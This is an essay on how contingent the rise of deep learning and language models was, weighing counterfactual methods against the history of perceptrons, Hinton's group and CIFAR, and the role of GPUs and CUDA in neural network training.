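# How contingent the rise of deep learning and language models was

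## What would it mean for the rise of deep learning to be contingent?

Deep learning is a way of building computer programs by training them on examples instead of writing out rules. It underlies software that recognises faces, translates between languages and answers questions in chatbots, and since 2012 it has replaced most rival approaches to artificial intelligence. Observers disagree about how much of this had to happen. An outcome is contingent if a small change in particular people, choices or accidents would have changed it. Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*, follows the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem in treating an outcome as more contingent the more sensitive it is to its starting conditions and to what happens afterwards. For deep learning, the question is how small a change would have been enough to give the world different AI, or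 the same AI much later.

### The technology and its chronology

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, combines them and passes on the result. To read handwritten digits, for example, a network takes the brightness of every pixel into its first layer of units and outputs ten probabilities from its last layer, one for each digit. Training finds good weights, using a collection of examples called a dataset. The weights start out random. The network makes a prediction for an example, and an algorithm slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This cycle repeats, often millions of times. A "deep" network is one with many layers. A language model is a network trained to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in a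 text, and it writes by repeatedly adding its prediction to the text.

Chipmakers developed the graphics processing unit, or GPU, for video games. An ordinary processor does its calculations more or less in order, while a GPU has hundreds or thousands of small processing units that work at the same time, each drawing a different part of the screen. Training a neural network also breaks down into many small calculations that can run at the same time, so GPUs suit it, although nobody designed the early ones for this.

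Neural networks are nearly as old as the field of AI. In 1958 the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was promoting the perceptron, a machine in which 400 light sensors fed about 1,000 artificial neurons, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Networks with a single layer could do little, and in the 1960s no one knew how to train several layers efficiently. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a solution, backpropagation, that others had found before them. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards, calculating layer by layer how each weight should change. By the mid-1990s banks were using Yann LeCun's networks to read cheques. But the networks failed on larger and more complicated images, and researchers drifted away. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost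 everyone by surprise* recounts how a Princeton student could still finish an AI course in 2008 believing that neural networks were a backwater.

By then, the hardware and data used in the revival were coming from elsewhere. In 2006 the chip company Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use its GPUs for things other than graphics. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li's group published ImageNet, a dataset of 14 million labelled pictures. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, in Toronto, entered the yearly ImageNet contest with AlexNet, a neural network trained on two Nvidia GPUs. Its error rate was 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. Almost every entrant in the following year's contest used neural networks.

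Deep learning took longer to succeed with language. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, an architecture that processes all the positions in a text in parallel during training, whereas the standard networks of the time processed them one by one. OpenAI trained larger and larger transformers on more and more text, and in 2020 presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and could attempt a new task given a few examples in its input. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which let people chat with a model from the same family and made the technology famous. In 2024 companies began releasing reasoning models, which they train to work through a long series of intermediate steps before answering (OpenAI's o1 was the first to become widely known). By 2026 they were using such models to build agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer, such as writing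 and testing software, with limited supervision.

### Whether, when, in what order, and under whose control

Each of those steps could have failed to happen, or could have happened at another time, in another order, or through other people. People who argue about inevitability often have different possibilities from this list in mind.

Whether a step would have happened anyway depends a good deal on how broadly one describes it. It is hard to think of a small change to history that would have stopped everyone, permanently, from training large networks on parallel chips. It is much easier to think of one that would have prevented the transformer, the particular design Google published in 2017. The history of biology has a parallel. Zhao's *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule* summarises Peter Bowler's book *Darwin Deleted* (2013), which imagines the nineteenth and twentieth centuries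 without Darwin. Bowler concludes that theories of evolution would still have emerged, but that natural selection would have played a smaller part in them, or none. Similarly, deep learning may have been inevitable even if the transformer was a fluke.

Timing matters separately, because "it would have happened anyway" could mean a delay of six months or of forty years. The order of developments also matters, because capable language models might have come after learning agents instead of before them, and the first widely used AI systems would then have behaved differently and had different weaknesses.

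Control is the easiest of these to overlook, and the telephone shows that it can be contingent even when the invention itself is not. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell filed his patent a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the same office. Western Union held the rights to Gray's invention, and *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) reports that its dispute with Bell's company cost millions of dollars before ending in Bell's favour in 1879. Filing first did not settle the matter, because until 2013 American law gave a patent to the first inventor rather than the first person to file. With two men that close to a patent, the telephone was coming in the 1870s whatever happened to either of them, but which company would own it remained open for three years after the filing. Similarly, a step in AI can be almost certain technically while it is still undecided whether a university,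 an advertising company or a government will get there first and set the terms of its use.

### Testing claims about what would have happened

A claim of this kind is a counterfactual, which says what would have followed if one stated thing in the past had been different. The historian E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactuals as "parlour games", and another historian, Richard Evans, complained that they often rest on thin evidence. Virmajoki has a good reply. Anyone who says that AlexNet caused the boom in deep learning already implies that without AlexNet the boom would have come later, or differently, or not at all. Historians who offer causes are therefore already making counterfactual claims, and may as well make them carefully.

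A claim about how history could have gone differently needs to specify what would have changed. Virmajoki's example is Arthur Eddington, the British astronomer whose eclipse observations of 1919 made Einstein famous. Eddington was a Quaker and took up a German theory partly to reconcile scientists after the war. Whether anyone would have made the observations in 1919 if he had not been a Quaker depends on whether we imagine him with some other faith or with no faith left in humanity. "Without Hinton" is just as vague. He might have left research in 1980, kept his ideas but lost his funding, or moved to a company ten years earlier, and each version removes something different.

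One proposed rule for counterfactuals, the minimal rewrite rule, allows only changes that could plausibly have happened. Some versions allow only options that people at the time actually considered. University of Turku's *Everything You Need to Know About Historical Counterfactuals* rejects this restriction because what contemporaries found plausible is a poor guide to what was possible. Few physicists of the 1890s, for example, expected the upheaval that followed. The history of AI supports the objection, since the strict version, applied in 2008, would have ruled out the deep learning breakthrough of 2012. The alternative is to stipulate a single change, leave everything else as it was, and trace the consequences. Robert Fogel did roughly this in 1964 when he modelled the American economy without railways and concluded that little would have been different.

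The surgical method has a limitation, which Evans noticed in Fogel's case. Taking railways out of a model measures how much they contributed but doesn't describe an America that never built them. Similarly, one could estimate how much slower AlexNet's training would have been without GPUs and still not know what engineers would have used instead. Any error in the factual record also carries over into the results. Understanding AI reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, created CUDA ahead of demand and against the judgement of investors, whereas IEEE Spectrum reports that the company was responding to researchers who were already using graphics chips for other work. On the first account, Huang's decision made a great deal of difference, while on the second, the same researchers would still have been there as customers for some other chipmaker.

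After choosing a change to history, we have to ask what person, firm or method would have filled the gap. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives some idea of how often such a replacement exists. The cleanest data come from structural biology, where teams deposit their protein models in a confidential database before publication, so economists can later see which teams were working on the same protein. About 2.9 percent of proteins had more than one team. A 1966 survey of scientists implies a similar figure. If the chance that somebody else publishes a given idea is *p* in each year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. With *p* at 2 to 3 percent, that is 54 to 67 percent, so if the typical paper were erased, its idea would probably still be missing two decades later.

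Important ideas attract more people, and if *p* is 10 percent, the chance of a twenty-year gap falls to 12 percent. Clancy concludes that the central ideas in human knowledge are robust and the minor ones are not. He thinks the important ideas most at risk are those whose importance shows only in retrospect, since few people are working on them. Neural networks before 2012 look like such a case, and language models after ChatGPT look like the opposite. Clancy acknowledges that the arithmetic is crude, because it holds *p* constant for twenty years and treats the ideas in each group as alike. There is some direct evidence, however, that replacements can be slow. When the First World War cut scientific contact between the two sides, their research topics grew more different each year. When ideas began to flow more freely across the iron curtain around 1990, an American mathematician found that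 Soviet colleagues had done extensive work on a kind of problem that had stumped him for twenty years.

Independent duplicates are the most popular evidence for inevitability. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples (quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Potter checked about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found some kind of multiple effort behind 105 of them, with multiple successes or near-successes in 72. These rates are many times Clancy's, which Potter attributes partly to looking only at important inventions. He adds that nobody foresaw the importance of some inventions on his list, which would count against Clancy's worry about fragile ideas, but he did not separate these inventions from the rest and calls this weak evidence.

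Duplicate discoveries are most misleading as evidence about contingency when they are not independent. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed processes for vulcanising rubber, but Hancock apparently began only after he obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked backwards from it. A copy made after a success is public shows that the success was easy to imitate, and knowing that something works is a large part of discovering it. A chatbot released by a rival company a few months after ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence of what that company would have released without ChatGPT. Better evidence comes from cases where the first discovery stayed hidden, such as the results that Henry Cavendish left unpublished at his death and other scientists later found for themselves. Such cases are rare because researchers stop working on a problem when they learn that it has been solved.

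Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, used citation data to get around the shortage of examples. They counted papers as duplicates when each displaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later authors cited the new one and stopped citing the old. From 12,564 influential papers, they concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable and that funding and infrastructure shape how and when they come. The data do not show that breakthroughs are inevitable. By their own account, the duplicates are not independent, since they cluster far more than chance would produce. One of their examples pairs Watson and Crick's double helix with Rosalind Franklin's, though Watson and Crick had used Franklin's measurements. The study also shares a selection problem with Potter's list, because a breakthrough that nobody made leaves no paper to count and no entry in a list of inventions. Even two teams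 who have never heard of each other have usually read the same textbooks and bought the same instruments. When they make the same discovery, it shows that the discovery was within easy reach given what the field already had, but leaves open whether the field had to get to that point.

Near misses, where someone almost succeeded, are also evidence, but it is hard to decide what counts as "almost". Julius Lilienfeld patented an idea similar to the transistor in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Labs filed its own patent, but the materials of the day would almost certainly have prevented a working device. His patent shows only that someone could think of the idea early, not that anyone could have built it then. Hindsight also makes abandoned projects look closer to success than they were, because we now know which missing piece would have saved them.

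The last test is how long it took for someone to take a step after it became possible. A short delay suggests that many people could have taken it, and a long one suggests that it needed somebody unusual. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, gives an extreme example. In 2022 Haithem Taha and a co-author published a theory of how wings produce lift, based on a nineteenth-century principle of mechanics that the pioneers of aviation could have used but did not. The test's weakness is that the result depends on the starting date. AlexNet differed little in design from LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but it had 60 million adjustable weights, compared with 60,000 in a network LeCun described in 1998, and neither the chips nor the pictures needed to train a network that size existed then. The delay was about two decades if counted from the design, but three years if counted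 from the release of ImageNet.

### The main positions

One view is that physical limits and economic incentives determine the path of technology and leave individuals little to decide. The AI company Mechanize has defended this view in an essay. A second view is that neural networks won because they happened to suit the available hardware, which the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery, and that luck of other kinds decided much of the rest. A third view is that the growth of cheap computation sets the rough pace, while people determine the details and dates.

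The historical record should look different under each view. If incentives fix the path, several teams should have reached most of the important steps independently, and few steps should have come long after their ingredients were available. The lottery view is harder to support because it requires evidence that a rival method would have done as well on hardware nobody built. Mabrok argues that training, peer review and funding all favour work within an established framework. That would explain why the record might lack such a rival, but it would not show that one existed. On the third view, breakthroughs should follow the falling price of computation, even when the people and ideas involved have little in common.

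## Did neural networks survive only because a few researchers persisted?

Most researchers gave up on neural networks twice, first in the late 1960s and again in the 1990s. A popular account credits the 2012 boom to the few who carried on through the second slump, especially Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award. If that account is right, deep learning depended on the careers of perhaps a dozen people. We can test it against the first slump, when nearly all the leading American groups stopped working on neural networks.

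### The perceptron controversy

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what Rosenblatt's machines could not do. For example, a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, cannot switch on only when exactly one of them is 1. The unit switches on if the weighted sum of its inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is greater than a threshold θ. To respond to either input alone, it needs w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. To stay off when both inputs are 0, it needs θ ≥ 0. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are 1. An extra layer of units solves the problem, but nobody working on perceptrons had a good way to train one. Minsky and Papert had no comparable proof about networks with more layers, but they judged that extending perceptrons in this way would be sterile.

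Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed many of the people involved and found that researchers had begun leaving the field before *Perceptrons* (1969), the book usually said to have ended it. Papert (1988), who wrote the book with Marvin Minsky, compared the usual history, including his own part in it, to a fairy tale. Bernard Widrow's group had already left the field, and Widrow thought the book's proofs were irrelevant to the more sophisticated systems his group had built. A group at the research institute SRI stopped in 1966, when the money for its machine Minos ran out. By 1969 it was doing robotics within symbolic AI, the approach Minsky favoured, in which programmers write rules for manipulating symbols.

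Only Rosenblatt was still building perceptrons. He wanted one of them, Tobermory, to see, hear and speak. His money came mainly from the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which typically had $40,000 or $50,000 to give. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it had chosen to fund symbolic AI. Rosenblatt also lacked a security clearance because he had been involved in a peace movement during the Korean War. A Cornell colleague blamed Rosenblatt's last financial troubles on the Mansfield Amendment, which from 1970 restricted the Pentagon to funding research with direct military relevance.

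Two ONR officials who had dealt with Rosenblatt doubted that more generous ARPA funding would have brought deep learning forward by decades. Marshall Yovits told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless with the components of the time, and Marvin Denicoff called it "too easy an answer" that more money would have meant more progress. Both had their agency's decisions to defend, but Rosenblatt's colleague David Block conceded part of their point. In his 1970 reply to Minsky and Papert, Block complained that they had mistaken a temporary handhold for the final structure, but he also admitted that work on four-layer perceptrons had been difficult.

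In a later article, Olazaran argued that the official history of the debate grew out of symbolic AI's rise and its need for legitimacy. This helps to explain why so many people read a proof about simple networks as a verdict on all neural networks. The verdict then reinforced itself when, in 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for their own. But none of this shows that researchers would have had working multilayer networks in 1970 if the verdict had been more favorable.

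However, no one in the dispute knew how close the missing training method was. *2011* (Schmidhuber, 2021) traces backpropagation to a 1970 Finnish master's thesis, in which Seppo Linnainmaa used it to study rounding errors, and dates its first application to neural networks to 1982. Jürgen Schmidhuber led a rival group in Switzerland and has a large stake in who gets credit for deep learning, so his judgements of importance need more caution than his dates. If more people had been working on neural networks in the 1970s, one of them might well have applied backpropagation to them sooner.

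Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. His death meant that the three groups best placed to answer Minsky and Papert had all either left the field or lost their leader, yet neural networks were popular again by the late 1980s. A few people had carried on elsewhere, including Stephen Grossberg in the United States and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan, but prominent figures in the revival, such as Rumelhart and Hinton, had come from psychology rather than from Rosenblatt's laboratory. I think this is the best evidence we have against the view that neural networks survived only because a few researchers persisted, since anyone who has a computer and wonders how brains learn is likely to try simulating neurons sooner or later. Losing its early proponents probably delayed the field by many years rather than ending it.

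### Why most researchers preferred other methods

Turning away from neural networks during the second slump was more reasonable than it now looks. Hinton concedes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute* that in the 1990s other machine learning methods worked better on modest-sized datasets, which were what most researchers had.

The support vector machine was the most important rival. It separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. If the boundary is w·x + b = 0, the width of the gap is 2/‖w‖, so training means making ‖w‖² as small as possible while keeping every example on its correct side. (A softer version lets some examples cross the boundary, with a penalty.) This is a convex problem, which means, roughly, that the quantity to minimise is shaped like a bowl, so a computer that moves downhill cannot get stuck in a valley that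 isn't the lowest. Two laboratories with the same data and settings would get the same classifier. A function called a kernel extends the method to curved boundaries while keeping the problem convex.

Training a neural network offers no such assurance. The network's error surface has many valleys and flat stretches, so the result depends on the random starting weights and on settings that researchers learned to choose by experience. Support vector machines also had stronger theoretical support. Mathematicians could use the width of the gap to put a limit on a support vector machine's likely error on new examples, whereas a network with more weights than examples seemed certain to memorise its data. Graphical models, another popular choice, let researchers write down which quantities depend directly on which others and then calculate probabilities from them. Their assumptions were open to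 inspection in a way that a trained network's weights were not.

The way the field judged success also mattered. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how American government funders, disappointed with AI in the 1980s, pushed it towards benchmarks, shared datasets on which researchers compare the accuracy of their methods. This brought in methods from probability and statistics. It was reasonable for researchers to choose whatever scored best. According to Understanding AI, support vector machines still won the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011, though nobody had yet entered a deep network against them.

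Support vector machines had two drawbacks that mattered little with a few thousand training examples but more with larger datasets. A standard support vector machine with a kernel compares training examples with one another, so the computation grows at least with the square of their number. It also relied on people to decide which features of an image to measure, while a deep network can learn its own.

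### CIFAR and the papers of 2006

The argument that neural networks depended on a few people centres on the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a mostly publicly funded body that supports groups of researchers across universities. In 2004 Hinton, Bengio, the vision researcher David Fleet and others persuaded it to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. About fifteen people had met in a Vancouver hotel to make the case. Mel Silverman, who recommended programmes for CIFAR, noticed that the room went quiet when Hinton spoke. Silverman was a physician and did not share most computer scientists' low opinion of neural networks.

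CIFAR's article *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) lists LeCun, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Seung, Max Welling and Ruslan Salakhutdinov among the early members. The budget was small. Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2015) records $2.5 million for five years in 2004 and the same amount again in 2009, or $500,000 a year for the whole programme. (A figure of about $10 million over ten years also circulates, and may include other funding.) Divided among fifteen people, $500,000 would be about $33,000 each, too little to run laboratories but enough to bring people together. The programme held several workshops in most years and a five-day summer school every year from 2005 to 2011, the first with 28 participants.

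The programme's early years also produced the result that made deep networks respectable again. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal at each layer as it carries it back through the network. With the units then in use, the signal usually shrank, so the layers nearest the input learned very slowly. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way around this, and Hinton and Salakhutdinov described a related method in *Science*.

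Their idea was to train the layers one at a time before using any labels. The first stage connects every pixel of an image to every unit in a single hidden layer. Given an image, the network switches hidden units on or off at random, with probabilities set by the pixels and the weights. It then works backwards from the hidden units to reconstruct the pixels, and forwards again from the reconstruction to the hidden units. If v is the state of a pixel and h the state of a hidden unit, the weight between them changes by

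Δw = ε × (average of vh for real images − average of vh for reconstructions),

where ε is a small step size. A connection grows stronger if the pixel and the unit are on together more often for real images than for reconstructions. The hidden units gradually come to represent patterns that recur in the data, such as pen strokes. The researchers then fix these weights, treat the hidden units' outputs as new data and train the next layer in the same way. When the stack is complete, ordinary backpropagation adjusts all of it using labelled examples. It now starts from weights that already describe the images quite well, so even the lowest layers need only small corrections.

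This pretraining turned out to be unnecessary for many of the tasks that made deep learning famous. In 2010 Schmidhuber's group broke records in recognising handwritten digits using plain backpropagation without pretraining. Schmidhuber quotes a reviewer who called the result a wake-up call to the field. With many labelled examples, faster chips and better choices of units and starting weights, backpropagation could train all the layers from scratch, as it did for AlexNet. Hinton's group was still working on pretraining in 2012. Hinton lists a paper on improving it at the same conference as the AlexNet paper.

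Pretraining may have mattered more for the people it attracted. In 2009 Hinton's students Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl used it to train networks that recognised speech sounds. By 2012 Hinton was writing a joint paper on speech recognition with researchers from Microsoft, Google and IBM. Engineers who had heard for a decade that deep networks could not be trained now had a method for training them and a published explanation of why it worked. Most of them could later train deep networks without pretraining, but fewer would have been working on these networks to discover this if pretraining had not attracted them.

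### Who else was still working?

But several other groups kept neural networks going or had already developed parts later used in the boom. Many of them used convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights to every part of an image. The table draws partly on Schmidhuber's references and adds any connection each group had with Hinton or CIFAR.

| Group | Work | Connection |
|---|---|---|
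| Jürgen Schmidhuber, Switzerland | LSTM, a network for sequences, with Sepp Hochreiter (1997); digits without pretraining (2010) | No close one apparent |
| Sven Behnke, later in Bonn | Layered networks for interpreting images, from 1999 | No close one apparent |
| Kunihiko Fukushima, Japan | An early deep convolutional network (1979) | No close one apparent |
| Alex Waibel and colleagues, working in Japan | Convolutions trained by backpropagation for speech (1987) | Hinton co-wrote the 1989 paper |
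| Yann LeCun, Bell Labs | Reading handwriting and cheques | Former postdoc of Hinton's; later in the CIFAR programme |
| Patrice Simard, Microsoft | Convolutional networks for documents (2006) | Had worked with LeCun at Bell Labs |
| Andrew Ng, Stanford | Learning features from unlabelled data | Early member of the CIFAR programme |

A simple count gives seven groups, but several were less independent of Toronto than their locations suggest. By the time of the CIFAR programme, the Japanese work of 1979 to 1990 mattered mainly as published ideas that anyone could use. That leaves two groups, Schmidhuber's and Behnke's, that were active in the 2000s and had no obvious connection to Hinton. The true number is probably higher, since Schmidhuber's references concentrate on vision and on work his own group built on. Even Schmidhuber's 2010 result was not wholly independent, because it addressed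 a question about pretraining that Hinton's papers had made important.

The cheque readers also made neural networks more likely to survive, because banks would use a system that worked whether or not neural networks were in fashion. At one point LeCun's system was reading more than 10 percent of the cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book by Cade Metz that Understanding AI quotes. But the business did not lead Bell Labs on to general image recognition, so it did more to preserve the technique than to extend it.

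Koch and Peterson credit deep learning's victory to large datasets and better computing rather than a major intellectual advance. If they are right, the persistence of particular theorists should matter less, since any competent group with the chips and the data could have demonstrated the method. I find this convincing about the technique, though somebody still had to think it worth trying. Benchmarks made that easier, because a neural network researcher in 2010 could enter a contest and win it, whereas Rosenblatt had to persuade funders that his machines had a future.

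### Removing CIFAR, then Hinton

If CIFAR had turned down the proposal in 2004, Hinton would still have kept his laboratory. He lists grants from 2002 worth $121,000 a year from Canada's science research council and $200,000 a year for a research chair, plus $487,714 for computing equipment. Some of the chair money presumably paid his salary, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that CIFAR was almost alone in supporting neural networks. The 2006 papers would probably still have been written too, since Hinton had published the learning rule behind them in 2002, and both Teh and Osindero had completed their doctorates under him by 2004.

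Contact between groups would have suffered. Researchers in Montreal and New York would have had fewer chances to learn the new methods directly from the people developing them, and students elsewhere would have had no summer school. My guess is that this would have delayed the spread of deep learning by between a few months and two years. Removing CIFAR from 1987 onwards would also remove the support its first AI programme gave Hinton when he moved to Toronto. But he and James McClelland had already won $394,843 at Carnegie Mellon from the Office of Naval Research, which had once funded Rosenblatt's work, so the most likely loser would have been Canada.

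Losing Hinton's group would have set the field back more. In 2001 Hinton stopped directing a neuroscience unit in London and returned to Toronto. If he had left research instead, the CIFAR programme would probably not have existed either, because the 2004 pitch relied so much on his standing. Pretraining would have come later or not at all, and so would the speech results of 2009. Schmidhuber's group would still have had its digit results, and perhaps also DanNet, its prize-winning image network of 2011, since neither needed pretraining. LeCun's convolutional networks would also have been available. So pretraining had replacements that were at most a few years behind it, and in some respects ahead.

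The students would have been harder to replace. Hinton's doctoral students in these years included Salakhutdinov, Mohamed, Dahl and Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI. Some of them would surely have gone into machine learning anyway, but a student picking a subject in 2005 had good reasons to choose support vector machines or graphical models. A contest victory by researchers in Switzerland could have convinced companies of the value of neural networks within a year or so, but those companies would then have found few people trained in them to hire.

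An earlier change would also have done more damage. If Hinton had left research in 1980, Rumelhart and Williams might still have popularised backpropagation, but LeCun would not have had his year as a postdoc in Toronto, and the later collaborations between Toronto, Montreal and New York would have needed another organiser. Schmidhuber's and Behnke's groups would then have been much closer to being the only ones left.

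## Was it luck that graphics chips suited neural networks?

Between 2009 and 2012, Behnke's group in Bonn, Schmidhuber's in Switzerland and Hinton's in Toronto all trained neural networks on graphics cards made for video games. If these cards suited neural networks by pure coincidence, then luck had a lot to do with when deep learning arrived.

### Why one chip does both jobs

A high-definition screen has over two million pixels, and the IEEE Computer Society says a graphics chip should refresh most of them at least 30 times a second. That is about 60 million pixel colours a second, too many for a single processor. But each colour takes only a short calculation that rarely depends on the neighbouring pixel's result, so a chip can apply one instruction to many pixels at once.

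Training a network consists mostly of similar calculations. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant. To calculate a whole layer for many examples at once, a programmer puts each unit's weights in a row of a table W and each example in a column of a table X. The layer's sums are then the matrix product WX, plus the constants. The chip can calculate each entry of the result independently of the others, as it can each pixel. Most of the work in backpropagation is also matrix products.

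Multiplying two tables of N rows and N columns takes N³ multiplications but involves only 2N² input numbers, so the chip uses each number N times. This reuse helps because a processor can usually multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from memory. Dally and Keckler of Nvidia point out that games had already pushed chip designers towards fast arithmetic and fast memory.

Graphics chips therefore suited neural networks for a simple mathematical reason. But someone else could have paid for a chip that did such sums cheaply, or paid for it earlier or later.

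### From shaders to CUDA

Early GPUs could perform only a fixed set of drawing operations. They became programmable around 2001, according to Jon Peddie Research's *How graphics became artificial intelligence*. A game studio could then write a short program, called a shader, for the chip to run on every pixel. Researchers quickly found other uses for shaders. Scaruffi's *Intelligence is not Artificial* reports that Scott Larsen, a student at the University of North Carolina, used a GPU to multiply matrices in 2001.

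Anyone using a graphics chip for other calculations had to present the data to it as an image and read the answer off another image. The Next Platform describes how this made work difficult for a small research group at Stanford, because few people knew enough about both computer graphics and a field such as molecular dynamics. The group built Brook, a system that let people write parallel programs in a language close to C, which is widely used, and translated them for the GPU. Ian Buck, who led this work, took it to Nvidia in 2004. *The Evolution of the GPU*, in Computer Graphics World, reports that Stanford researchers had also shown that such computing worked on chips from ATI, Nvidia's main rival. Dally and Hanrahan give much of the credit for GPU computing to government-funded academic research of this kind, though both of them took part in it.

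ATI announced a plan for general computing on GPUs on 29 September 2006, and Nvidia introduced CUDA on 8 November. Newton (2007), in *ATI, NVIDIA Reach for High Performance Computing Status*, compared them a few months later. ATI cited a 20-fold gain in a seismic study for the oil industry, but it was announcing a direction rather than a product. Nvidia had a C compiler, which turns ordinary C code into instructions for the chip, but only one of its cards supported CUDA at the time. At the University of Massachusetts, the time needed to combine X-ray images into a three-dimensional picture fell from five hours to five minutes.

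Buck told Computer Weekly, for *CUDA at 20* (2026), that CUDA cost Nvidia billions and made no money for ten years. OnMSFT reports that Huang has said it raised the company's costs by 50 percent when its gross margin was 35 percent, and that Nvidia's market value fell to about $1.5 billion. Huang was probably describing a narrower category of costs. A company with a 35 percent gross margin spends $65 to produce every $100 of sales, and a 50 percent rise would take that to $97.50, wiping out nearly all the margin.

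Investors had other reasons to sell. Nvidia's shares fell 31 percent in one day in July 2008, after the company cut its sales forecast to 17 percent below what analysts expected and announced a charge of $150 million to $200 million for defective chips (Moritz, 2008, *Miss by chipmaker Nvidia rattles investors*). CUDA may have left the company with less room for such mistakes, but it did not cause that fall.

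Accounts differ on whether Huang created CUDA ahead of demand or in response to researchers, and both are partly right. Researchers were already computing on graphics cards, and Nvidia had hired one of them, but there were far too few to justify putting CUDA into cards for millions of gamers. In a longer version of the podcast interview, quoted in theGeek.games' *How Did Nvidia Survive the CUDA Crisis 20 Years Ago?*, Huang says that GeForce, the company's brand of gaming cards, brought CUDA to everyone. In one small example of the result, Tramel wrote a neural network in CUDA as a master's student, although he had no great interest in machine learning research (*CUDA Perceptron in 2008*, 2025).

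Without CUDA, ATI would have been the obvious replacement. It had the chips and a plan, and Brook had already shown how to make them easier to program. But ATI had just been bought by AMD, a maker of ordinary processors, and Newton thought it was tying its plans closely to those processors. A weaker rival to Nvidia might have lost interest during the years when general computing on GPUs earned little. Convenient tools could plausibly have arrived one to three years later. The larger effect would have been on which company gained control, because researchers were likely to end up buying chips from the company whose tools they learned first.

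### The experiments of 2004 to 2009

*GPU implementation of neural networks* (Oh and Jung, 2004) reported an early result from Seoul, almost three years before CUDA. The network looked for text in images by examining an 11-by-11 window of pixels at a time. An ATI graphics card ran it about 20 times as fast as an ordinary processor, or CPU, even though packing the data into image form took nearly nine-tenths of the card's time. But the network was already trained, so the test didn't measure training speed. Oh and Jung also didn't describe the CPU or say how well they had written its code, so the speedup is hard to interpret.

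In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), Steinkraus, Buck and Simard described training neural networks on a graphics card. Handwriting recognition systems took weeks to train, and one of the three had seen several attempts to speed up such work with special hardware fail. An Nvidia card trained a network with 1,000 hidden units 3.3 times as fast as their basic code did on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. However, a mathematical library from Intel made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast, which reduced the card's advantage to a factor of 1.5. For a network with 200 hidden units, the Pentium with the library was faster than the card.

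An ATI card was seven times as fast as the basic code but useless for commercial training. Training makes a great many tiny changes to the weights, and because the card stored numbers in 24 bits rather than 32, some of those changes were too small to register. The resulting network made about twice as many errors, though the card was accurate enough to run a network after training. A chip with the right overall structure could therefore fail because of a detail that mattered little for games.

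Steinkraus, Buck and Simard considered support vector machines, decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and several others before settling on neural networks. They rejected the others for needing too much access to memory. Because the list included support vector machines, this is the best direct evidence that hardware affected which method won. But it concerns the graphics cards of 2005, which had a slow connection to the rest of the computer. Much of the work in a support vector machine is also adding up products of numbers, so better cards might have suited it too. Simard had also worked with LeCun, so he was not choosing a method from scratch.

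In October 2006, a month before CUDA, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard did the same for convolutional networks in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*. They turned convolution into one large matrix product by copying every patch of the image, overlaps included, into its own row of a table and multiplying the table by the weights. With a good library, this made training on a CPU 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast. Training on a GPU was 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as the original CPU code, or about a third faster than the improved CPU code.

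So researchers did not need CUDA to think of training neural networks on GPUs, or to do it. But a speed advantage of 1.3 to 1.5 times was too small to change anyone's research plans. Steinkraus and colleagues expected the advantage to grow, because the latest graphics cards were twice as fast as the previous generation and CPUs were improving more slowly.

The large gains came after CUDA. Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, reported that a GPU was 95 to 115 times faster than a CPU. One of their largest networks took 34 milliseconds per training image on the GPU and 3,752 on the CPU. But their CPU code used only one of the processor's four cores. If all four had shared the work perfectly, the speedup would have been 24 to 29 times. If a tuned library had also made the CPU code 2.2 to 3.0 times faster,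 as in the Microsoft experiments, the speedup would have been about 8 to 13 times. The chips' peak speeds suggest a similar advantage of about 11 times. The card could do 1,063 billion operations a second, and the CPU roughly 94 billion if each core did eight per clock cycle.

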